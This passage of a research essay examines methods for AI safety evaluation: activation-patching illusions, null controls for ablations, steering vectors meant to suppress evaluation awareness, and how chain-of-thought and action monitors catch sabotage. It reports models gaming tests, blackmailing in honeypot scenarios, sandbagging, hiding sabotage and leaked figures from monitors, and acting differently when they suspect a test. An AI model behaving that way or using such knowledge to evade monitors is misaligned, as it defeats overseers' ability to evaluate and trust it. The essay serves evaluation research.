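The two sides agree on much. Wu and colleagues accept that the geometry behind the illusion will be common in MLP blocks, and they call the work extremely valuable. Makelov and colleagues accept that DAS can find directions the model really uses and that the illusion doesn't make subspace patching unfit for interpretability. They also accept that they have not proved how common the illusion is. They recommend searching in the residual stream and checking how a patch produces its effect.

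The remaining disagreement is mostly about what is being claimed. A successful patch shows that pushing a model along v changes its output, but not that the model uses v on ordinary inputs. An explanation of why a deployed model sabotages its work requires the second claim.

### Distance is a poor detector

One safeguard is to measure how far each patched activation lies from natural ones and distrust the outliers. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested this by planting hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Most of the pathways fire only when their input goes beyond the most extreme value on the benchmark prompts, so they leave normal behaviour on those prompts unchanged. Switching the pathways off shows whether a successful intervention depended on them.

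On a task about choosing "he" or "she", distance to the nearest natural activation detected these false successes with an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46, which is worse than guessing. Interventions that succeeded through a hidden pathway were often closer to natural activations than the others, so discarding the outliers would have made the problem worse.

Liu and Chen's alternative is to look at what happens in later layers. They rerun the patched model while holding each later MLP neuron within the range it shows in natural runs with the same answer. If the model's preference for the new answer largely disappears, the intervention probably relied on unusual activity. This detected false successes with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. (For one type of pathway, the procedure practically switches off the planted units, so Liu and Chen treat that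 result as a sanity check.)

Spreading the pathway over 128 neurons that each stayed within their natural range made detection much less effective, with an AUROC of 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. As in the disc example, only the combination of values was abnormal. Projecting the activity onto patterns seen in natural runs helped in some settings, but no version was reliable.

DAS was especially good at finding the pathways. When Liu and Chen trained it on models with the more visible kinds of pathway, 81–100% of its successes on the pronoun task came mainly through those pathways. These figures don't show how common the problem is, because the researchers had planted strong pathways just outside the natural range, where an optimiser would easily find them.

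In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on out-of-range activity. In one test of subject–verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did. But for that test, Liu and Chen had barred DAS from the directions most likely to carry the answer, so it had to use other directions. The low rates are encouraging for ordinary patching, though the check could have missed pathways in which each value is normal on its own.

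Nadaf's toolkit for reward models automatically flags unusual activations using the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how many standard deviations an activation lies from the average, accounting for how its coordinates vary together. The default threshold of 2 is reasonable for a single number, but if an activation has d dimensions that vary roughly normally, a typical natural value lies about √d from the average. With 768 dimensions that is about 28, so the default would flag nearly every natural activation.

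The toolkit then labels a flagged patch as pernicious if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference in score. A patch that correctly identified an important component would also have a large effect, so this rule can't separate the two cases.

A comparison with a nearby position is often more useful. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) studied how Gemma 3 27B reports its confidence in an answer. Interventions at the newline right after the answer changed the reported confidence, but the same interventions one token later had no effect. They displaced the activations by a similar amount at both positions, within the normal variation between trials, so general disruption can't explain the result. The interventions could still have activated a hidden pathway that only the newline can reach. However, with a shorter prompt, blocking attention to the newline also disrupted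 the report, and that test inserts no foreign activation.

### Training patches to stay closer

Grant and colleagues also tried to reduce the displacement. DAS normally learns only from whether a patch produces the right answer. They added an auxiliary loss, which is an extra quantity for training to minimise. It compares the patched activation ĥ with a target h*, the average of natural activations in which the relevant variables already have the values that the patch is meant to create:

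L = ½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½cos(ĥ, h*)

The first term penalises distance from the target and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. In the 7-billion-parameter model, giving this loss a small weight reduced the earth mover's distance without reducing the accuracy of Boundless DAS.

The other tests used small networks trained on artificial data with ten classes and two relevant dimensions. Training on behaviour alone gave a distance of 0.032 along those dimensions, and a modified version of the loss lowered it to 0.007. Accuracy was above 99% in both cases. The directions found with the modified loss also transferred better to classes with different spacing. Across 30 training runs, a 0.1 increase in the distance during training was associated with a drop of about 3.4 percentage points in accuracy on the new classes.

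This is evidence that staying closer to natural activations can be useful, but the transfer result comes only from the artificial tasks. The loss also reduces both harmless and pernicious displacement, so a smaller distance does not guarantee that a hidden pathway is gone. Liu and Chen had some success with a more targeted penalty on unnatural activity in later layers. In GPT-2, it cut the share of DAS successes that came mainly through planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%. However, when they prevented DAS from using the genuine directions, the penalty did not remove the false successes.

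Grant and colleagues' method has a practical limit for safety research because building h* requires natural examples of the state that the patch should produce. If a model almost never sabotages anything, researchers will have few examples to average.

### An equally large random disturbance

Even without a hidden pathway, a replacement may do damage simply because it makes a large change in a sensitive place. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) measures how much of an ablation's effect this explains. MambaVision is a family of image classifiers that combine attention with Mamba blocks, which process a sequence by updating an internal state at each step.

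Kousar and Zia replaced each block's output with its mean. If x is the normal output and x̄ the mean, this adds the disturbance

Δ = x̄ − x

For the comparison, they shuffled the entries of Δ and added the result at the same place. This shuffled disturbance, which they call a size-matched null, is exactly as large as the real one, but its direction is unrelated to what the block computed. They used ten different shuffles for each block and tested everything on 50,000 images.

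In the smallest model, which has 12 such blocks and normally classifies 82.2% of images correctly, the accuracy lost in percentage points included:

| Block | Type | Real ablation | Shuffled disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2B4 | Attention | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| L2B5 | Attention | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| L2B0 | Mamba | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| L3B2 | Attention | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| L3B3 | Attention | 0.23 | 0.04 |

An ordinary ablation would rank L2B4 as the most important block, but the shuffled disturbance there does at least as much damage. After correction for testing 12 blocks, L3B3 was the only block where the real ablation did significantly more damage than the shuffled disturbance. L3B2 also passed against another null, which kept each entry's size but randomly flipped its sign. Averaged over all 12 blocks, the real ablation and the shuffled disturbance differed by less than 0.05 points.

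A real ablation and a shuffled one could do equal harm for different reasons, the first by losing information and the second by adding nonsense. But across the blocks, real and shuffled damage had a rank correlation of 0.83, which would be a surprising coincidence if they were unrelated. For this model, Kousar and Zia seem right that the ranking mainly reflects how large each disturbance is and how sensitive its position is.

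The blocks' content clearly matters, but when one block is missing, the others seem to compensate, as in self-repair. Removing all six attention blocks together caused a loss of 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of their separate effects. The equivalent shuffled disturbance caused a loss of 7.8 points, even when the researchers kept the disturbances in different blocks aligned with one another. For the six Mamba blocks, the loss was 3.9 points from removal and 1.8 points from the shuffled disturbance.

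The comparison also depends on the network. In two attention-only image classifiers, DeiT-Small and Swin-T, real ablations lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 and 1.0 points more than their nulls, respectively. These gaps differ from MambaVision's partly because single ablations do little damage in MambaVision. Relative to the total damage, the effect of content on accuracy was about the same size in the smallest MambaVision model as in Swin-T, and much larger in DeiT-Small.

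A random disturbance can also be a bad baseline. In DeiT-Small's first layer, shuffling caused a drop of 10.1 points and the real ablation a drop of only 1.4, because shuffling can move large values into places where the network normally has small ones. Relying on a single shuffle can also be misleading. Three blocks in the largest MambaVision model seemed to matter for their content when Kousar and Zia used one shuffle, but not when they used ten.

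The study covers image classification, and its one experiment on a language model tests a different technique, so none of these percentages carries over to language models. It still shows that a convincing ranking of components can arise mostly from the size and position of the disturbances, which makes the comparison worth running elsewhere.

*DV-Lens* (2026) used a similar control in language models, but changed their weights instead of their activations. Targeted changes succeeded 30.8% of the time on average, while random changes of the same size succeeded 3.1% of the time. Size alone therefore explains little of that result, although the experiment used only one random draw per setting.

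Suppose overwriting a component lowers an agent's sabotage rate from 30% to 12%, and several equally large shuffled disturbances lower it to about 14%. The component's content then accounts for only about 2 of the 18 points. The rest may come from disrupting the agent so badly that it can no longer carry out a plan. Measuring its score on ordinary tasks under the same disturbances would help test this.

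## Suppressing evaluation awareness by steering

Steering pushes a model's activations in a direction that researchers have chosen for its meaning, unlike a shuffled disturbance, whose direction has no particular meaning. Safety researchers can use it to make a model behave as if nobody were testing it. Steering is attractive because it does this without changing the text. Rewriting a scenario to look less like a test changes the scenario, and editing out a model's remarks about testing can leave the underlying awareness intact.

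To make a steering vector, researchers write pairs of texts that differ in one respect, such as "This is a safety evaluation" and "This is a real deployment". They run the texts through the model and save the activations at a chosen layer. If aᵢ is the activation for the evaluation text in pair i, and bᵢ the one for the deployment text, the vector from n pairs is

v = (1/n) Σ (bᵢ − aᵢ)

During the test itself, they add a multiple of this vector to the model's activations:

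h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. A positive α pushes the model towards deployment and a negative one towards evaluation.

Subtraction cancels whatever the two texts in a pair share, and averaging over many pairs reduces accidental differences. Systematic differences remain, including any the researchers didn't intend. Suppose a model represents suspicion of a test along one axis and formality along another. If the evaluation texts average (3, 2) and the deployment texts average (1, 1), the steering vector from evaluation to deployment is (−2, −1). Adding it removes two units of suspicion but also one unit of formality.

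### What the steered run estimates

Evaluators want to know how often a model would misbehave in the same situation if it did not think it was in a test. They can't observe that rate, so they use the steered rate in its place. The change they measure has two parts:

steered rate − unsteered rate = effect of losing the awareness + effect of everything else the vector does

Suppose that losing evaluation awareness would raise an agent's blackmail rate by 12 points, but the steering vector also makes the agent more cautious, which lowers the rate by 12. The evaluator sees no change and wrongly reports that the agent behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test. If the vector instead makes the agent reckless without reducing its awareness, the rate may rise by 12 points, and the evaluator wrongly reports that the agent behaves better when it suspects a test.

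The usual safeguard is a control vector, which researchers build in the same way from a contrast unrelated to evaluation. If control vectors hardly change the behaviour, the second part of the sum is probably small.

### Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic has reported steering experiments in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, its researchers looked for internal features that had become more active in the later stages of training. Some of these concerned evaluations, and one AI safety. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how the researchers steered along these features and along contrasts, such as the contrast between a statement that the following scenario was fiction and a statement that it was real. The model then mentioned testing less often and sometimes misbehaved more. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet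 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, the features were active on the emails that Anthropic used to tempt the model into blackmail.

According to published notes on *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, a later paper by Hua's team, one of the vectors left Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour unchanged, while another raised it to 8%. If both had removed the same belief and nothing else, they should have produced the same rate, so at least one must have removed too little or changed something else.

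Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* concludes that the model's recognition of evaluations influences some of its behaviour even when it doesn't mention them. It adds that this need not involve strategic deception, since thinking about a test might remind the model of its ethical principles. That would make the model less sinister, but its behaviour would differ just as much between testing and deployment. More reassuringly, in every attempt to suppress this recognition, the model behaved at least about as well as Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, and typically better.

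Anthropic also analysed transcripts to see whether the features' activity predicted a run's outcome. This avoids the main weakness of steering because it uses the model's natural variation between runs. The features explained a small share of the variation in misaligned actions, even among runs where the model never mentioned testing.

The relationship was weaker still when the researchers used only the prompts. They treat this as some evidence that the features help cause the remarks about testing, because the model had not yet written anything. But the same prompt should always produce the same activations, so they must be comparing different prompts. A more contrived prompt could activate the features and also change the model's behaviour without the features causing that change.

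The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026. Its main result, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, is that suppressing evaluation awareness modestly increased misuse and cooperation with harmful system prompts, with limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic gives two interpretations. The model may be more willing to assist misuse in real deployment than its tests suggest. Or the model may recognise misuse partly by wondering whether a request is a test. In that case, it would also do this with real requests, and the steering removed a safeguard that normally operates.

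Mowshowitz remarks that the second reading shouldn't be hard to test. One way would be to apply the vector to real misuse attempts from ordinary use. If the model normally refuses them but complies when steered, the suppressed representation was helping it refuse misuse outside tests. If steering makes no difference, the first reading becomes more likely.

It is also unclear how much awareness the steering removed. Mowshowitz says that it reduced the model's remarks about testing but, at least on some measures, had little effect on awareness the model did not verbalise. If so, the modest rise in misbehaviour could understate the rise that would occur if the model no longer suspected a test at all.

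A probe that reads activations along v can't show whether steering has removed the model's belief that it is being evaluated. Adding αv automatically changes the probe's reading by α‖v‖², even if later layers compute exactly what they did before. The check needs other evidence, which natural language autoencoders could provide. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. During the audit of Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. They could also show whether such beliefs survive in the layers after the steering.

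The blogger kingjinsight reports that suppressing Claude Opus 4.7's representations of being evaluated led to more deceptive behaviour. By contrast, the newest card, for Claude Mythos 5.2, gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, evaluation awareness changes the model's behaviour, as cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

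The card does measure how common the awareness is. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this influenced a substantive choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

Those numbers make the missing estimate more important. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of its audit transcripts, and its evaluation awareness affected a different 43%. Without that awareness, it might misbehave in anywhere from 2% to 45% of them.

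### A model with a known answer

Nobody knows how Claude would act in these scenarios if it were sure they were real, so nobody can check whether steering gives the right rate. Hua and colleagues avoided this problem in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* (ICLR 2026) by building a model organism whose deployment behaviour they could measure directly.

They started with a Llama Nemotron model with 49 billion parameters and trained it further on documents about itself. The documents described it as using Python type hints during evaluation but not during deployment, and as recognising anything related to a fictional company called Wood Labs as a sign of evaluation. *Anton de la Fuente's Shortform* explains that the team then trained the model to keep its evaluation behaviour when the system prompt contained this cue, even if the user claimed that it was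 now deployed. A highly capable model presumably wouldn't believe such a claim either.

Steering nevertheless made the model act as if it were deployed, even with the cue still in its prompt. Hua and colleagues built their vector from the original model, before any of the extra training. This strengthens the design, because the vector can't simply have picked up traces of that training. It also matches the position of an evaluator who doesn't know what a model might be hiding.

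Knowing how the model behaves in deployment also helps in choosing the steering strength. In de la Fuente's figures, the model showed its evaluation behaviour 26% of the time in deployment. A steered rate of 50% would mean that the vector was too weak, and a rate of 5% would mean that it was doing something besides removing the model's belief that it was being evaluated. Evaluators of a real model don't have this deployment rate, so they must choose a strength without knowing whether it is too weak or too strong.

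De la Fuente found that user messages written to look like system messages reduced the evaluation behaviour to 29% without any steering, and Hua replicated the effect. The model was therefore easier to persuade than its training was supposed to make it. Steering clearly works on such a model, but the experiment is weaker evidence that it would work on a model that no message can convince.

Type hints are also morally neutral. If a vector removed the model's awareness of the test but also made the model more reckless, the experiment could still look like a complete success, because recklessness may not affect type hints. In a blackmail test, researchers would mistake the same side effect for hidden misalignment.

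Training created the link between awareness and behaviour here, so the link was guaranteed, but it may be missing in other cases. *Eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage* studied sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The author built an evaluation-awareness direction from a dataset that varied evaluation framing separately from text format. The direction distinguished evaluation from deployment framing with an AUROC of about 0.81, but it did not detect the sabotage.

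### Top shelf, bottom shelf

The most serious challenge to these experiments comes from the UK AI Security Institute's Model Transparency team, led by Bloom. The team's 2026 work, *Reproducing steering against evaluation awareness in a large open-weight model*, repeated Anthropic's approach on GLM-5. The team had already found signs that GLM-5 games alignment honeypots, scenarios designed to tempt a model into misbehaving. Smith's AI-generated news article, *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, describes the results without giving rates.

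The team used Anthropic's blackmail scenario and steered at every layer at once, as Anthropic had done. To check that steering did not badly damage the model's abilities, they monitored its scores on MATH, a set of math problems, and BFCL, a test of calling software functions. The target vectors came from contrasts between evaluation and deployment, and the control vectors came from unrelated contrasts, such as "She placed the book on the bottom shelf" and "She placed the book on the top shelf".

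The shelf vector changed the blackmail rate about as much as an evaluation vector did. GLM-5 typically blackmailed when the researchers steered it towards the bottom shelf. When they steered it towards the top shelf, it did not blackmail, and it often said that it was in an evaluation.

This isn't what a general disruption would look like. If R(α) is the blackmail rate at strength α, the effect of a vector splits into a part that reverses when the push reverses and a part that doesn't:

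reversing part = [R(α) − R(−α)] / 2

non-reversing part = [R(α) + R(−α)] / 2 − R(0)

Suppose an agent blackmails in 30% of unsteered runs. Steering with a vector that merely confuses the agent might lower the rate to 15% in both directions, so the reversing part of the effect is zero and the non-reversing part is −15 points. If a vector instead gives 55% in one direction and 5% in the other, the reversing part is 25 points and the non-reversing part is zero. GLM-5's response to the shelf vector resembles the second case, because the direction of steering mattered even though the vector's supposed meaning had nothing to do with blackmail or tests.

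The shelf vector was a poor control because it also changed how often GLM-5 said it was in an evaluation, which is what the target vector was supposed to change. Still, more talk of evaluation again went with less blackmail, as one would expect if the model behaves better when it suspects a test. Both changes could also come from a third, such as closer scrutiny of the scenario.

Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a possible change of this sort. In *Section 4b*, hugobowne summarises experiments in which vectors for positive emotions such as peacefulness reduced the model's deliberation and increased its destructive actions. Vectors for frustration, paranoia, or traits such as perfectionism had the opposite effect. If less deliberation is enough to make a model behave worse, any vector that shortens its reasoning could look like one that removes evaluation awareness. Comparing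 how much the model deliberates under the target and control vectors would help distinguish these two effects.

GLM-5's response was also irregular. Its behaviour did not always move steadily in one direction as the steering got stronger, so a test at a single strength could be misleading. And one vector could reduce the model's remarks about testing while also reducing misaligned actions in the runs without such remarks. That seems to contradict the idea that awareness restrains the model, but a change in which runs stay silent can produce the same pattern:

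| | Runs that mention a test | Silent runs | Blackmail in silent runs | Blackmail overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 60 | 40 | 20 of 40 (50%) | 20% |
| Steered | 20 | 80 | 24 of 80 (30%) | 24% |

In this invented example, no run that mentions a test ends in blackmail. Steering stops 40 runs from mentioning a test, and four of them now end in blackmail. The 40 runs that didn't mention a test even without steering behave as before, and 20 of them end in blackmail. The blackmail rate among runs that don't mention a test therefore falls from 50% (20 of 40) to 30% (24 of 80), although steering made no run safer.

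The UK team still believes that Anthropic's experiments are probably revealing real evaluation gaming, but wants more work before anyone relies on them. This seems right, because the shelf result removes much of the support that steering gave the claim but isn't evidence that the claim is false. Smith goes further and suggests that laboratories should rely less on unrelated control vectors because these aren't neutral. But the controls were useful here, since without them the team could have taken the effect of the evaluation vector at face value.

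The team also tried two vectors that changed what the model thought the test was for, such as measuring its capabilities instead of its safety. Preliminary results suggest that these may work at least as well as trying to hide that it was a test. Zhuang and Aranguri found that Qwen3-32B complied with harmful requests 24 to 46 points more often in runs that mentioned a capability test than in runs that mentioned a safety test, under every steering condition they tried. This is an independent reason to separate the two beliefs, since a vector that suppresses both could raise or lower compliance depending on which was more common.

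Test awareness doesn't always improve behaviour. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) steered three open-weight reasoning models towards and away from test awareness, and found that the size and direction of the effect depended on the model and the task. Steering towards awareness made the models more likely to carry out harmful tasks presented as hypothetical. A model that thinks it is being tested may see less reason to refuse.

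### How unusual is the target's effect?

A single control vector can expose a problem, but evaluators need many to measure how unusual the target vector's effect is. Suppose the target is an evaluation vector that raises an agent's rate of misconduct by 12 points. An evaluator also tries 20 control vectors, and three of them raise the rate by at least as much.

If the evaluation vector were just another vector of the same sort, it would be equally likely to take any of the 21 places in the ranking. The chance that it would do at least as well as it did is

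p = (3 + 1) / (20 + 1) = 4/21 ≈ 0.19

The extra 1 in each half of the fraction counts the evaluation vector itself. A result this strong would turn up about one time in five even if the vector's connection with evaluation were irrelevant, so the 12 points are weak evidence of gaming. (This is not a 19% probability that the effect is spurious. That would also depend on how plausible gaming was to begin with.)

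The number of controls limits how strong the evidence can be. With one control, p can't fall below 1/2, and an evaluator needs at least 19 to reach 0.05. But more controls don't help if many of them have large effects. If 60 out of 400 had effects as large as the target's, p would still be about 0.15.

The evaluator must also decide in advance whether to count changes in one direction or both. If four more controls lower the rate by at least 12 points, and the evaluator would have reported a change either way, the right figure is (7 + 1)/21, or 0.38. The controls also have to be reasonably independent, because twenty sentences about books on different shelves amount to little more than one control.

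Discarding controls such as the shelf vector only when they turn out to have large effects on evaluation awareness would make the target vector look better than it is. It is fairer to keep all the controls, measure how each one changes both awareness and misconduct, and check whether the two changes are correlated. If the vectors that reduce awareness most also raise misconduct most, gaming becomes more plausible, even if the target vector does not stand out from the controls.

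### What makes a control comparable

A control vector must shift the model's activations as far as the target vector does. Two sentences that differ only in "top" and "bottom" may give a short vector, while two long descriptions of an evaluation and a deployment give a long one. If the target has length 8 and the control has length 2, the same α shifts the activations four times as far with the target. Researchers can correct for this by rescaling the control to the target's length.

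Steering at many layers makes this harder, because each layer adds to the same running total. Suppose researchers add a vector of length 1 at each of 80 layers. The sum has length 80 if all the vectors point the same way, but only √80, or about 9, if they are at right angles to each other. Two sets of vectors can therefore have the same length at every layer while their sums differ ninefold in length, even before counting how the network reacts. A good control should match the target both in the length of its vectors and in how their directions line up across layers.

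Control vectors built from contrasts between real sentences are usually a more demanding test than random vectors. In a space of d dimensions, a random vector typically has only about 1/√d of its length along any given direction. With 6,000 dimensions that is 1.3%, so a random vector will hardly affect whatever controls blackmail unless the push is very large. Random vectors are still useful for showing what a push of that size does in general. A vector built from real sentences lies among the directions the model uses to process text, so it is more likely to affect the model's behaviour. The shelf result suggests that evaluators need these sentence-based controls.

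Both kinds of vector should also get the same amount of tuning. If an evaluator tries the target vector at five strengths and reports the one with the largest effect, they should do the same for each control.

Finally, the steered models must be about equally fluent. An agent too damaged to follow its email thread won't attempt blackmail, so a control that does this damage will make the target look more dangerous by comparison. Ordinary benchmarks may miss the damage. Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off hidden behaviours in 16 models by steering, and found in *Ghost Hunt* (2026) that multiple-choice tests can miss damage to a model's written answers. Evaluators should therefore score each steered model's writing on ordinary tasks of the same kind as the safety test.

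*Ghost Hunt* also shows why comparisons with controls are useful. The researchers built their direction from the six questions Anthropic had used in its sleeper-agent probes. Steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions, even though such probes had detected defection almost perfectly. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but building one requires knowing the trigger.

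Side effects are common in steering. *SteeringControl* (2025), a benchmark, separately measures how well steering changes the intended behaviour and how much it changes other behaviours (entanglement). Both varied by model, so a vector that showed no side effects on GLM-5 would need new controls on Claude.

### The missing pole

A steering vector has two poles, and a result can come from either one. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* built a vector from 270 pairs of prompts. Positive strengths pushed the model towards believing that an automated grader would assess it, and negative strengths pushed it towards believing that a human would. Each prompt included a task, such as a simple coding problem, and the authors recorded the activations at the last token before the model's reply. Steering towards the automated grader made the model less aligned in tests that included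 murder and corporate espionage scenarios.

The obvious explanation is that thinking about an automated grader makes the model behave worse. But the push also takes the model away from thinking about a human. If G, H and N are the average activations for an automated grader, a human evaluator and no statement about grading, then

G − H = (G − N) + (N − H)

Steering along G − H adds the mention of an automated grader and removes the mention of a human reader in one step. Suppose this raises misconduct by 20 points. If G − N raises it by 2 and N − H by 18, where N is "no statement", the model's behaviour depends mostly on whether it expects a person to look, but steering along G − H alone can't show this. The misalignment disappeared when "no statement" was one of the vector's poles. The effect therefore depended on the particular pair of poles, and G − H alone doesn't establish what mentioning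 an automated grader does.

Evaluation awareness raises the same problem. The safety claim is about a model that doesn't think it is being tested, so the steering vector should point from evaluation texts to neutral ones. The usual vector points from evaluation texts to deployment texts, so it may also insert a belief that everything is real, as some edits to a chain of thought can. Using neutral texts would let evaluators test the effect of removing the first belief separately from the effect of adding the second.

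The two poles can also differ in more than one respect. A commenter who replicated the automated-grader results tried one vector for who the evaluator was and another for the criterion of assessment. These are some of the scores, all at the same strength:

| Steering | Agreeableness | Machiavellianism | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77 | 34 | 19 |
| Original vector | 62 | 34 | 33 |
| Evaluator only | 68 | 44 | 42 |
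| Criterion only | 70 | 27 | 13 |
| Random (Gaussian) | 78 | 31 | 24 |

The original vector did not change Machiavellianism, apparently because two opposite effects nearly cancelled. The evaluator part raised it by 10 points and the criterion part lowered it by 7. On power-seeking, the evaluator part alone had a larger effect than the original vector. The smaller differences are weak evidence, because the commenter described this work as rushed and the random vector changed power-seeking by 5 points. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* still shows how a vector from one well-matched set of prompts can combine several contrasts.

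### Models that notice or resist steering

Hardly anyone steers a model in ordinary use, so a model that noticed the steering would have a new reason to suspect a test. To study whether models can notice steering, researchers use concept injection, which Jack Lindsey first carried out in late 2025. They add a vector for some concept to a model's activations and ask the model whether it notices anything.

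Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, reproduced these experiments on a wide range of models and called the results fairly messy. Much of the apparent success could have explanations other than introspection. For instance, an injection might just make a model more likely to answer yes, which researchers can check by asking an unrelated question under the same injection. Only developers can run this check on the models that most plausibly introspect. Those are also the models whose safety tests matter most, so their developers should run it.

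Steering could also be difficult even if the model doesn't detect it. In *The Hydra Effect*, later layers partly restored what an ablation had removed, and a similar response could weaken the effect of a steering vector. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* tried to steer models of different sizes away from facts they knew. The range of steering strengths that changed the answer without breaking the model was narrower in larger models. The author suspects that a clear fact is harder to steer against than a hazy inference, such as whether a scenario is a test, so evaluation awareness may remain easier to suppress. If that range disappears, however, evaluators may not notice, because they would see no change in behavior whether the vector failed to remove the awareness or the model wasn't gaming its tests.

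A drop in the model's remarks about testing isn't enough to show that a vector works. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no such remarks in most of the open-weight models it surveyed on misalignment scenarios, so those models leave little to reduce. Even when the remarks disappear, the behaviour may depend on something else. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four open-weight models in the same way while the models either filled in a questionnaire about risk or performed a task that involved taking risks. Across nine ways of building the vectors, largely separate directions controlled what the models said and what they did.

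A better check is whether the vector can undo the known effect of a cue. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) added a one-line notice to the start of a task that tempts models to cheat, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. If a vector removes evaluation awareness, steering Fable 5.2 with the notice in place should bring its cheating back up towards 34%, while control vectors of the same size should not.

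## Removing signals from a monitor

Researchers can also leave the model unchanged and withhold one of the signals its monitor reads: the model's actions (its answers, tool calls and their results), its chain of thought or its activations. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal system that starts with activation probes, followed by a model-based reviewer and then an investigative agent.

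Developers want to know what each signal contributes, partly because they may not keep all of them. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI predicts that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

The usual test gives different monitors different parts of the same runs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares three monitors that all get the model's inputs. The first also gets the chain of thought, the second gets the actions, and the third gets both. These monitors only read what they are given, so researchers can test them on recorded runs without changing what the model did.

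### Blank, swapped or rebuilt

Suppose a monitor reads both actions and reasoning. It catches 75% of sabotage and wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs. An evaluator blanks the reasoning field, sees detection fall to 40%, and concludes that the reasoning adds 35 percentage points to detection.

Blanking the reasoning field lowers the monitor's catch rate from 75% to 40%, but it also lowers the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.2%. This monitor adds up evidence from both fields, so with one field empty, fewer runs of any kind reach its threshold. The evaluator then builds a monitor for actions alone and sets its threshold to flag 1% of harmless runs again. This monitor catches 60% of harmful runs. Reasoning therefore adds 15 points to what a well-adjusted monitor can catch from actions alone. The other 20 points of the drop come from using a monitor on input it wasn't set up for.

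Leaving the reasoning field blank shows what happens if the reasoning goes missing and nobody adjusts the monitor. This scenario is plausible, since OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra writes empty or nearly empty chains of thought more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Filling the field with reasoning from another run tests whether the monitor uses the match between the reasoning and the actions. The field looks normal, but its contents describe the wrong run. If most runs are harmless, most acts of sabotage will be paired with innocent reasoning, which may make the monitor less likely to flag them than a blank field would. The mismatch can also trigger an alarm, for example if the reasoning discusses a database while the actions edit a login page. Taking the replacement from another run of the same task makes these false cues less common, but sabotage will still usually be paired with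 innocent reasoning.

Rebuilding the monitor without a signal shows what a developer would lose after adapting, so it is the best guide to whether the signal is worth keeping. But like retraining an image classifier, it reveals little about what the original relied on.

### What one signal is worth

Suppose the evaluator also builds a monitor that sees only the reasoning, and it catches 70% of the sabotage at the same false-alarm rate. Removing reasoning from the monitor that sees both signals lowers the catch rate by 15 points (75 − 60), and removing actions lowers it by 5 (75 − 70). These drops are small because the signals overlap, so either can largely make up for the loss of the other, like the backup heads in GPT-2. The two drops alone could therefore suggest that neither signal matters much, although a monitor using either one by itself catches most of the sabotage.

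The credit each signal gets depends on which one the evaluator adds first:

| Order of addition | Credit to reasoning | Credit to actions |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, then actions | 70 | 5 |
| Actions, then reasoning | 15 | 60 |
| Average | 42.5 | 32.5 |

A monitor with neither signal could catch 1% by flagging runs at random, which the table treats as zero. The averages, called Shapley values, add up to the full 75 points and don't favour either order. They divide credit fairly, but no decision about this monitor changes detection by 42.5 or 32.5 points. A developer who stops recording actions loses 5 points now, but would lose about 60 if a later model's reasoning became uninformative.

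In OpenAI's standard tests, monitors that could read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors limited to actions. But when OpenAI instructed models to sabotage a reconstruction of its own systems and hide this from the monitors, monitors with access to actions did significantly better than those with only the chain of thought. An evaluator who used only one of these settings could rank the two signals in the wrong order for the other.

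Comparisons between models need a baseline too. GPT-6 Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol when the monitor read its chain of thought, alone or with its actions, and higher when the monitor read only its actions. Most of the drop when the monitor read the chain of thought came from shorter chains that omitted or weakened the evidence. In several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared chains of similar length. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) identifies length as a possible confounder for the same reason.

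Whether to correct for length depends on the question. Matching on length tests whether Astra's reasoning is less revealing than equally long reasoning from Sol, but it compares the models at different reasoning settings. An operator who runs both at medium effort gets shorter reasoning from Astra, so the uncorrected gap is the relevant one for that operator.

The higher action-only score is only partly good news. In some tests, Astra's final answers more often cited what had influenced them. In another, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra scored better because it hid them less skilfully. OpenAI says Astra had no less intention to conceal them.

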